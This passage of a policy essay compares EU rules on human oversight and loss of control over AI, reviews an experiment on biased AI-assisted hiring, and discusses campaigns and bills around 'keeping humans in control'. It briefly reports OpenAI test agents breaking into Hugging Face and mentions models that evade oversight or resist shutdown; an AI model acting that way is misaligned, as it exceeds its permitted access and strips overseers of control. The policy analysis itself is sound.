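Like the conditional ban in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the Code allows development to continue only if a condition is met. But the Declaration's conditions are scientific consensus and public support, whereas under the Code each company defines what risk is acceptable and decides whether its model meets that standard. The company must justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Outside experts must usually test the model too.

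The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, including many no longer at the frontier. They also supported a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff, because companies' risk assessments are of limited use if nobody in government can judge them.

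The Code's definition of loss of control concerns control over an AI system, so it largely leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which every model might still obey its owner. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that loss of control now appears in the Code, American legislation and companies' safety policies, but policymakers still lack a shared, usable understanding of it.

The two parts of the AI Act differ in whom they protect, who has to act and what counts as failure.

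| | Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Loss of control (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | People affected by a high-risk system, such as job applicants | The public and society as a whole |
| Who acts | The system's provider, the organisation using it and the assigned overseer | The few companies that provide the most capable models, under the AI Office |
| When | The provider prepares for oversight before sale, and the overseer acts during use | During development, before release and during use |
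| What counts as failure | Overseers cannot understand, overrule or stop the system, or lack the competence or authority to do so | People cannot reliably direct, change or shut down the model, or the company proceeds despite an unacceptable risk |

Both sets of rules can apply to the same product. If the retail chain's screening tool runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI has to assess whether people could lose control of the model. The tool's maker has to design it so that people can oversee it, and the chain has to appoint someone competent to do so. The recruiter can stop the tool, but the model would keep running for everyone else. OpenAI's assessment would not show whether the tool gives mothers lower scores.

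The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also shows this division. Hacking exercises are not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not cover the agents that OpenAI was testing. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, tells companies to review their safety procedures after serious incidents or near misses that suggest a model's risks may be unacceptable.

### When the duties apply

Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties on most high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes how lawmakers hurried to finish this amendment before the old deadline. They published it on 24 July.

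The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date of the rules for AI systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act, including hiring and credit. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

The Act's oversight duties may never apply to many older systems. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will apply to a hiring tool already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A retail chain that bought its screening tool in 2026 and left it largely unchanged might therefore never have to appoint an overseer under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a program that scores benefit claims, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

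The rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The EU can therefore already enforce duties on loss of control over advanced models, but the duty to let a recruiter overrule a CV score has been postponed and is still a year away. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the postponement largely to delays in technical standards and official guidance. The Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on business. Neither reason implies that lawmakers considered everyday problems less important.

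Companies still have little official guidance on how to carry out oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, cover only which systems are high-risk. In them, the Commission promises further guidelines on meeting the requirements and notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already issued a *Human oversight guideline* devoted to Article 14.

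A European technical standard on human oversight is also in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft for comment as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the comment period ended on 7 October. DIN says the draft covers terms, requirements and guidance for any sector, primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The standard should therefore help the maker of a screening tool more than a recruiter who has to decide when to overrule it.

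### Do overseers correct machines?

Article 14 depends on people noticing and correcting a system's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected of them. He also concluded that the promise of oversight helped governments justify faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight would work before they adopted an algorithm.

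While the AI Act was still a draft, Walter (2023) similarly proposed that governments test human oversight and not rely on it where it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment that comes close to such a test. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes the experiment, which examined hiring and lending decisions in Italy and Germany.

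They first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023 they had 528 people add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. The same people also played a game that simulated repaying a loan. Each received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and then decided how much to return to the lender.

The researchers then trained programs to predict who would do well. The "generic" programs used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" programs did not use gender or nationality. They were about 85% accurate, compared with about 91% or 92% for the generic ones. The researchers had no separate test data and cautioned that the programs might do less well on new applicants.

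That summer, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking acted as employers and lenders. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair program and 477 from a generic one. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

The researchers warned participants using a generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed these participants how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, including that men gained points and women lost points because of their gender.

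This did not make people more careful with the generic programs, which they were as likely to follow as the fair ones. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This bias disappeared with a fair program and turned into a bias against women with a generic one. The generic programs also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair ones did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet the professionals often did not follow the machine's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most of them would have earned more by following either kind of program every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

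The Commission's summaries of the experiment emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, and EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. Both summaries are accurate. Overseers rejected much of the advice, but the advice they followed was enough to shift the outcome against women.

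Article 14 warns overseers about trusting a machine too much, but participants in the experiment often overruled the machine, partly to favor the applicants they preferred. Frequent overrides can make an overseer look independent without making the decisions any fairer.

The experiment was artificial, with a few euros at stake and five minutes of arithmetic in place of a job. It also paid people for picking good performers, not for being fair. Because the generic programs were more accurate, anyone who noticed their bias had a financial reason to go along with it. Real recruiters may feel similar pressure. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

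The result also concerns bias, which is harder to spot than an absurd mistake. A recruiter might well notice if the tool gave a qualified accountant a score of zero for accounting. The programs of 2023 were simple statistical models, whereas today's AI can write a fluent argument for each recommendation. This could make people more trusting or give them more to check.

There is still little evidence from real recruitment with newer systems. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study the fairness of recruiting decisions, report that few studies directly compare decisions made by people, by AI and by people with AI's help, despite all the research on algorithmic hiring.

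### Training, time and authority

Defenders of oversight can reply that the Act requires more than the experiment provided. Article 26 calls for competent people with training, authority and support, while the participants got a brief explanation before choosing. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Defenders can also argue for human judgement where a program lacks information. HIIG, a German research institute that studied automated lending, considers people indispensable in credit decisions, particularly in ambiguous cases.

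The experiment contradicts part of this reply, because the outcomes were biased even though the participants had authority, many had relevant experience, and they knew that the generic program could discriminate. They made the final choice every time. About 44% had worked in their field for more than five years, and 55% often used decision-support software. A recruiter using a commercial tool might never find out that it could discriminate.

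More time would help recruiters catch some errors, such as a qualification that the program missed. But discrimination often becomes visible only across many decisions. Rejecting one woman may look reasonable even when the program is rejecting 70% of women and only 50% of men with similar CVs. A recruiter who sees applicants one by one could miss that pattern, however long they spend on each.

The researchers did not compare trained overseers with untrained ones, so the effect of training remains largely untested here. A course about automation bias might have done little for these participants, who already distrusted the programs. They would instead have needed practice in distinguishing good reasons for an override from personal preferences, and information about how their past choices had turned out.

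*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that employers also change the organisation around the overseer by monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions, letting staff explain why they overrode a recommendation, and showing them data on their own performance and biases. This is more promising than relying on one alert person. In the experiment, removing gender from the program reduced gender bias more than letting people overrule a program that used it, which fits the Act's treatment of oversight as a backstop.

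Human involvement can do more than catch errors. *Better together*, a scholarly article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, also counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. Someone refused a benefit may want an official who listens and takes responsibility for the decision, even if that official would have refused the claim as well. But listening is not much use if the official has no power to change the result.

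The 2026 amendments weakened a related training duty. Companies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who worked with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they only have to support the development of that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level. The separate duty in Article 26 to give overseers the necessary training remains, but it does not specify what they should learn or how to check that they have learned it.

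Following Walter's proposal, the maker of a CV-screening tool could test human oversight by inserting known errors among the tool's recommendations. It could then count how many errors recruiters catch with and without training, and with two minutes or ten for each application. Article 14 does not prescribe such a trial, but it does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", which gives regulators a reason to ask for the results. Companies that sell hiring tools have until December 2027 to produce them.

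## The case that a broad meaning wins supporters

The European Union already has laws on both human oversight and loss of control over advanced models. The United States has no comparable federal law, and some American campaigners think they will get one only by building a much larger movement than fear of extinction could produce. They hope the broad meaning of "keeping humans in control" will help. A teachers' union, a church and a group worried about superintelligence can all use the phrase, work together on shared goals, and later press together for measures that would prevent a catastrophe.

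Ben Cumming, head of communications at the Future of Life Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper noted that these allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. Defenders of the broad message can count this as an advantage, because a campaign that required every member to share those fears would be much smaller.

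The Pro-Human AI Coalition makes the same argument about organisations: "No single organization can redirect the course of AI development alone." Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers told Nguyen that she wanted a "key demanding coalition" of political opponents to force the government to act. She also said that "you start with a statement of principles".

### How a signature could lead to a demand

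A shared phrase makes joining easier. Signing Ekō's petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, requires a name, an email address and a country. Someone can sign it in a minute without deciding whether superintelligence is possible or when it might arrive. Organisations risk more by joining, since their leaders have to defend the decision to members, but few members will object to humans being in control.

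A broad meaning lets groups with different priorities sign without giving any of them up. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* for its "animating vision" but noted that some provisions on liability and competition still needed work. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, also signed. She still puts children first, and told Axios that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good one on children's online safety (Curi, 2026). In New Orleans, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute kept hearing people say that if they got AI wrong, "we will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues."

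Working together may build trust. Weingarten found that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". A literature review by the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) found that existing ties between organisations help coalitions form and last, and that organisations working on several issues can connect separate movements. Unions and churches both work on several issues.

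In September 2026 the institute organised a "Pro-Human Assembly". Curi reported that the planned speakers included Bannon, Sanders, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears. Sharing a programme for a day is only a small sign of trust, but they had few other reasons to meet.

Finally, organisers can ask the coalition to back more specific requests. In May, more than 60 allies of President Trump sent him a letter urging him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before their release, even though the White House preferred light regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bannon and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, signed both this letter and the Declaration.

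However, Bannon is a poor example of the broad message leading someone to a stronger demand. The Future of Life Institute lists him, along with Beck, Susan Rice and Richard Branson, among the initial signatories of its earlier call for a ban on superintelligence. A better example would be a parents' group that joined because of chatbots and later campaigned for the ban.

Broad coalitions have changed policy before. Eaton and Weir (2015), in *The Power of Coalitions*, describe how a wide-ranging coalition won a place in California's health policy, which business had dominated in private. This took place between 1980 and 2010, which is slow for campaigners who think superintelligence could arrive before 2030. However, only certain kinds of coalition make success more likely, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, which draws on seven years of research covering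 more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions in American politics.

### Strategic ambiguity and coalition magnets

Strategic ambiguity is the deliberate use of wording that different groups can agree on while reading it differently. In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg used the idea to challenge the usual advice to be as clear as possible in organisations. He argued that people in organisations have several goals, often conflicting, and that being clear about one can damage another. For example, a union leader may want to protect jobs, stay on good terms with an employer that uses AI, and work with conservative churches. She can say that humans must remain in control without endangering any of these aims.

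According to Eisenberg, ambiguity promotes "unified diversity", in which people share an abstract aim but keep their own reasons for it. Ambiguity also makes change easier, because an organisation can reinterpret its aim without abandoning it. A campaign might this year use "human control" to demand a right to appeal against decisions made by welfare software, and in two years use it to demand international inspections of AI chips.

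His third claim is that ambiguity reinforces what people already think of a speaker and preserves privileged positions. Supporters who trust the Future of Life Institute will probably read its wording generously, which helps the institute keep its leading role. This is less comfortable for campaigners who want an equal partnership.

Some research treats ambiguity as an obstacle, because partners bring different aims to a joint project and often do not state them. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast this research with the view that ambiguity can be a resource.

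The policy scholars Béland and Cox applied a similar idea to politics in 2016. They call an idea a coalition magnet if it can draw together groups that might otherwise have different interests. Such an idea has several possible meanings, and influential people use it to build a coalition. One of their examples is sustainability, which an environmentalist can understand as protecting forests and a company as growth that will last.

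"Human control" can refer to control over a decision, a system or society's future, and the Future of Life Institute has used the phrase to bring groups together. Béland and Cox (2024), in *How framing strategies foster robust policy ideas*, write that sustainability and solidarity remained attractive ideas even when circumstances changed and opponents tried to discredit them. Campaigners would want "human control" to last in the same way, since critics already dismiss the institute's work as doom-mongering.

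But sustainability and solidarity both caught on, so they offer little evidence of how often such ideas fail. *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas*, by Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello, compares two ideas that the European Commission promoted to the EU's member governments, one that succeeded and one that failed.

The successful case was the "Europe of Knowledge", a phrase the European Commission used to promote cooperation on education. Germany and France took it to mean skills and jobs for young people, Finland emphasised information technology, and Italy and Ireland lifelong learning. Germany feared interference in its schools, but officials promised that nobody would impose a single model. In 2000 the governments agreed on common objectives and benchmarks, and later developed shared tools for comparing qualifications.

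"Solidarity" in asylum policy was the failure. In 2012 governments endorsed a "toolbox" of ways to help countries where many asylum seekers arrived, but they still disagreed about who should be responsible for those people. Southern countries wanted to change the rule that usually makes the country of first entry responsible, northern countries blamed the southern ones for applying the system badly, and some eastern governments later rejected EU involvement altogether. The Commission could not turn solidarity, which everyone could support, into a major reform.

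Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello attribute the difference to trust and collaborative negotiations, which helped governments see that the education policy served their own interests. They present the cases as illustrations and do not claim to have tested the theory. If they are right, organisers who want a union to support a ban on superintelligence must persuade it that the ban would protect its members.

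That may be easier than persuading a government to accept more refugees. AI companies would lose a great deal from a ban on superintelligence, but a teachers' union or a church would lose very little, except perhaps some of the benefits that such AI might bring. The asylum reform failed to win over the governments that would have borne its burden, whereas the Declaration's organisers left AI companies out of their coalition.

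### Why "control" may attract more people than "safety" or "extinction"

Benford and Snow say that a frame resonates when people find it credible and it matters to them. Its credibility depends on whether campaigners are consistent, whether events seem to fit the claim, and whether people trust the speakers. How much it matters depends on whether it concerns values central to people's lives, matches their experience, and fits their culture's stories.

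"Human control" does well on several of these points. Supporters can point to a refused benefit claim or to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Coxon can speak as a former insider, much as Daniel Ellsberg and a retired admiral did for the nuclear disarmament movement. Many people have also argued with an automated system without success, so the message relates to their own experience more than a warning about human extinction does.

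Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord*, surveyed more than 5,000 participants in 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain, and compared their reasons for protesting with the organisers' messages. The two matched more closely when organisers talked about daily life than when they used abstract or technical arguments. The match was also closer when organisers blamed a specific person or organisation.

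Two Dutch student protests against education cuts illustrate this. In Amsterdam in 2010, organisers talked mainly about the knowledge economy and blamed the government and politics in general. Eight months later in The Hague, they also warned that students would lose opportunities for internships and time abroad, and they blamed a named minister. The protesters in The Hague shared more of the organisers' reasons than those in Amsterdam did.

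These results give some support to a message about everyday control, but not to the slogan "Keep humans in control" on its own. The slogan doesn't blame anyone, so campaigners have to add a culprit, as Ekō does by attacking Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Ketelaars also surveyed only people who had come to protest, and the same messages might work differently on people who stayed at home.

Talking about extinction can also discourage people. Benford and Snow report that activists in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was became less confident that they could do anything about it. The activists overcame this by appealing to duty. A campaign for human control gives people something they can try to keep, which may make action seem less hopeless.

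The phrase also expresses a value, while a warning about extinction depends on a forecast. To accept the warning, someone has to believe that AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone and that companies might fail to prevent it. A person who doubts both can still want people to have the final say over hospitals, schools and armies. *Valence, Policy Ideas, and the Rise of Sustainability* argues that an idea attracts people when its emotional quality matches their mood. Campaigning for humans to lose control is unattractive, so opponents have to attack the coalition's policies instead of its slogan.

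"Safety" is also a value, but it can sound like a technical matter for engineers to settle. An AI system could be perfectly safe and still take an actor's job. "Control" raises the question of who decided that it should. Each part of the coalition can connect this to something it already believes:

- Conservatives can use it to defend the family. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and their families, in the press release by Hardin.
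- Unions can use it to demand a say over how employers introduce AI.
- Faith groups can use it to argue that machines should not take over moral decisions or pastoral care.

The other words can still be useful. Weingarten told Curi that politicians should promise to "make safety as important as innovation", and ControlAI has won over many British lawmakers with a message about extinction. Humans in Control reports that its talk of common-sense rules, accountability and protecting families has appealed to people across party lines. This is the organisation's own assessment, though, and it admits that it still needs a more politically diverse team.

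### A recruitment calculation

A calculation shows why organisers might accept many recruits who care little about catastrophe. Suppose a campaign with a narrow message about extinction recruits 10,000 people, and 80% of them will back a demand aimed at preventing catastrophe, such as a ban on superintelligence, when priorities compete. The campaign then has 8,000 reliable supporters of the ban.

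A campaign for human control recruits 100,000 people instead. It wins more supporters for the ban than the narrow campaign's 8,000 if more than 8% of its recruits back the ban. At 5% it would have 5,000 supporters, and at 20% it would have 20,000.

These figures are invented, and the low threshold comes from assuming that the broad message recruits ten times as many people. If it recruited only three times as many (30,000), more than about 27% of them would have to back the ban.

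The calculation also counts every supporter equally, although some will work much harder than others. Suppose each of the narrow campaign's 8,000 supporters gives five hours a month, or 40,000 hours in total. If supporters of the ban in the broad campaign give half an hour each, that campaign needs 80,000 of them, or 80% of its recruits, to match that total. The number of supporters might matter more than their hours for a petition, but a few thousand committed people could be more useful than a long list of names for repeated meetings with members of Congress.

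The calculation also leaves out who sets the coalition's agenda. If 9% of the 100,000 recruits back the ban, the broad campaign has 9,000 supporters of it, more than the narrow one has. But the other 91,000 members would put something else first. If members vote on what to ask Congress for, they may choose child safety or jobs, and the campaign might never ask lawmakers for the ban. In the narrow campaign, supporters of the ban would easily win such a vote.

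If the founders choose the demands, a small group that cares most about superintelligence could speak to Congress on behalf of 100,000 people. The Future of Life Institute is well placed to do this because it convened the coalition and wrote the Declaration's preamble. However, members who joined over other issues might leave if they felt the institute was using them.

### Agreement on words, or on rules?

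Critics can object that a coalition like this agrees only on wording. Bannon and Weingarten may both say that humans must remain in control, but disagree once someone drafts a bill.

Defenders can point to the specific prohibitions in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, such as those on superintelligence and AI systems that resist shutdown. The Declaration would also stop companies from using an AI system to escape legal responsibility for their actions. Each of these rules is easier to disagree with than "humanity must remain in control". Attack of the Fanboy quotes Joe Allen as calling the Declaration "the product of painstaking consensus".

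Some evidence also supports combining a loose general aim with precise rules. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a study of documents at a cooperative, found that ambiguous bylaws let members reinterpret their goals and make changes they needed to become solvent, but ambiguous job descriptions left key positions dysfunctional and contributed to a crisis. By analogy, a campaign could leave "human control" undefined in its slogan but would have to say exactly what developers may not build.

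The objection still has some force. The Future of Life Institute asked signatories to agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so an organisation could later decline to support a particular ban. But it has signed a document that contains one, and other members can ask it to explain its refusal.

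## The case that concern about catastrophe gets lost

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse it, although he had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which includes a conditional ban. He credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

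He had reason to hesitate. The bill's ban is permanent, while the Declaration's could end once scientists and the public were satisfied. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, also defines superintelligence broadly enough to include AI that only matches human performance across many kinds of task.

Critics of the broad message would still see a warning in his answer. They expect a campaign for human control to attract many people and perhaps produce some laws, but to lose its concern about catastrophe. Listeners may take "keeping humans in control" in its familiar sense, and recruits may care more about other problems. Lawmakers may then satisfy nearly everyone by requiring a person to approve a machine's decisions.

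Worryingly, campaigners might not notice this, because the signatures, members and new laws they can count could all rise while support for a ban on superintelligence stayed the same. A group that asks only for the ban finds out much sooner if it is losing.

### What listeners hear

A volunteer who canvassed in New York for Alex Bores thought voters were ready to hear about catastrophe. Bores is a Democratic candidate for Congress who favours AI safety laws. The volunteer's LessWrong post, *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, draws on about 160 hours of canvassing since 2020, including five recent shifts for Bores. About 90% of the voters who stopped stayed for a full conversation about AI. The volunteer had never known an issue to work so well, and urged people worried about human extinction to spend more time talking to voters about it.

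A commenter replied that these voters were willing to talk about people abusing AI in mundane ways, which is a different subject. The commenter argued that most hostility to AI concerns its use by large companies, governments and employers, and that "loss of control" means this to ordinary people because they have no control over any of these. The commenter compared the volunteer to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem", meaning that so many people believe in alien spaceships, and conclude that the astronomers believe in them too.

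This could happen on a doorstep. A canvasser, thinking of a machine that nobody can switch off, says "we could lose control" of AI. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software agrees. Neither has any reason to ask what the other meant, so the canvasser counts another voter who is worried about existential risk.

The volunteer answered that nobody had claimed voters shared a particular estimate of the risk of extinction. The volunteer thought it was enough for voters to accept phrases such as "we could lose control over it", because the conversation then moved to a candidate who wanted companies to be accountable for mass damage. On this view, political alliances are made up of people who want the same thing for different reasons.

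That answer works well for an election, because a vote for Bores counts the same whatever the voter's reason. It works less well for a ban on superintelligence, which would not change the warehouse worker's shifts. The volunteer conceded something close to this, saying that a complete stop to AI development would now cause a recession and would split people who fear for their jobs from people who fear extinction.

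The evidence on both sides is anecdotal. The canvasser judged how well the conversations went, and thought the lesson applied mainly to college-educated voters. Another commenter had found that people mainly ask whether AI will take their job and whether it will take over the world, though they take the first question more seriously. So at least some listeners hear the catastrophic meaning without having it explained to them.

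### What recruits want

People who understand a demand may still sign it for reasons that have little to do with its purpose. Team Human publishes some of its creators' reasons for joining its call for a global slowdown. Lindsay Nikole signed "to protect the environment" and is also concerned about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation made with AI. The creator of Joseph's Machines cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and doesn't want to wait and see what more powerful systems might do.

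A slowdown could help with all of these, since companies would probably build fewer data centres and release fewer tools for making fake videos. But rules on clean power might more directly satisfy someone who signed because of the environment, and mandatory labels might do the same for someone who signed because of misinformation, though neither measure would delay superintelligence. A legislator who read these reasons could decide that the signers really wanted labels and clean power.

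One or two sentences on a campaign page can't show what Nikole or Hoyos would do if a government made that offer. People often have more reasons than the one they write down, and both of them signed a demand that goes well beyond their stated concern.

Polling gives a better idea of priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, carried out for the magazine The Argument a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. In the survey, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI in their top two.

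Subtracting that quarter from the 27% leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority. The other 4% or so who made it a priority did not think extinction likely. These figures are rough because of rounding, but they suggest that most voters who already care a great deal about AI care about something else it might do. A broad campaign will find its keenest recruits among them, while a narrow one would start with only the 2% or so who also expect extinction.

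### Quarrels over a wider message

Recruits with other priorities also change life for the people who were there before them. The quarrels over purity, efficiency and turf that Benford and Snow connect with frame extension are all easy to imagine in a campaign about AI:

- Purity is a quarrel about what the movement is for. A founding member may feel that a group set up to prevent extinction has no business campaigning about deepfakes.
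- Efficiency concerns time and money. An employee who spends a month on a child safety bill cannot spend that month briefing lawmakers on superintelligence.
- Turf concerns who owns an issue. Privacy groups and unions have worked on automated decisions for years, and may not welcome a newcomer who wants the same donors and journalists.

The LessWrong post already contains a small dispute over which policies belong in the cause. It calls bans on AI in mental health "ill-advised" and describes a ban on medical advice from chatbots as irrelevant to existential risk. A parent who joined the cause because a chatbot harmed a child might consider such a ban its main purpose.

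The sociologist Robert Benford studied quarrels of this kind in the American nuclear disarmament movement. In work published in 1993, he distinguished between disputes over what was wrong, what to do about it, and how to present the case to the public. He found that these disputes could damage a movement but could also help it, for example by dividing the work more clearly among its groups. A similar division may be happening with AI, where ControlAI briefs lawmakers about extinction while the Future of Life Institute brings unions and churches together.

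Research of this kind relies heavily on case studies. It shows that widening a message has drawbacks, but it seldom shows what would have happened if the same movement had kept its message narrow.

### A doctor's signature and a superintelligence ban

If lawmakers can satisfy a demand for human control with little effort, laws that require a human decision should pass more easily than laws that restrict the most powerful AI. California offers a close comparison.

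The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars health insurers from letting software refuse, delay or change a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. If the answer is no, the insurer must explain why and give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible. State regulators may inspect the software.

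For someone waiting for an operation, this is a real gain in control over a single decision. Senator Josh Becker, who introduced the bill, described it on his California State Senate page as "reinforcing human oversight". The California Medical Association, which represents doctors in the state, sponsored it (*CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere*, 2024).

Requiring a clinician's final approval was fairly easy politically for California lawmakers. Three insurance associations opposed the bill unless legislators removed the requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the Assembly's health committee passed the bill 16–0 and the requirement stayed in. The act's official summary notes that California law already provided for doctors and other qualified professionals to make the decisions it covered, so legislators were protecting an existing rule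 from new technology, with the support of a respected profession.

The act also has the same weakness as Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It gives insurers deadlines, normally five business days and at most 72 hours in urgent cases, but sets no minimum time for a doctor to spend on a file. A doctor who approved refusals without reading them would be breaking the law, but a regulator would have to catch it.

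Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 28 September 2024. The next day he vetoed another AI bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. One of his objections was that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, which is a concern about everyday uses of AI rather than catastrophe.

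This is good evidence that the everyday kind of control is easier to enact, but weaker evidence that one law took the place of the other. Technology companies had fought Senate Bill 1047 hard, and would have done so even if nobody had proposed a law on insurance. A year later Newsom also signed Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control.

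In Washington, the Sanders–Casar bill would go much further, pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. It had not become law by early December 2026.

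A bill from July shows that lawmakers don't always take "human control" in its everyday sense. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that this means a model doing something risky that its developer did not intend. Ignoring an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

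Moran described the bill as "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). He also said AI would keep advancing, "and it should". Steinhauser praised the bill two months before he withheld his support from the ban.

A kill switch is far more relevant to catastrophe than a doctor's signature. But someone who believes that a superintelligence would stop people from using the switch could say that this is also an easy way to meet the demand for human control. A company could install one and go on building more capable systems. Congress does not appear to have passed this bill either.

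Governments discussed the danger of superintelligence at length at the United Nations in September 2026, but no treaty restricts it. A UN scientific report warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Less than an hour later, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading AI companies had backed the idea of slowing down but had not helped work out the details. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for practical solutions.

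Ambiguity explains little of this failure. Trump knew that people were warning of human extinction, and he mocked them by comparing them to those who had warned about global warming. He also argued that whoever gets superintelligence first wins. A campaign that talked only about extinction would have met the same objection.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also held four international summits on AI, and the agenda steadily widened. The summits' final statements show how their treatment of loss of control changed.

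| Summit | Who agreed | Loss of control in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "Unintended issues of control", in a passage on possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Models that evade human oversight, as a possible "severe risk" |
| Paris, February 2025 | Dozens of countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Not mentioned |
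| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and Britain | Not mentioned |

The declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley used the same words about control and "alignment with human intent" that later appeared in a recital of the EU AI Act. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the wording a B+ and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or everyone dying.

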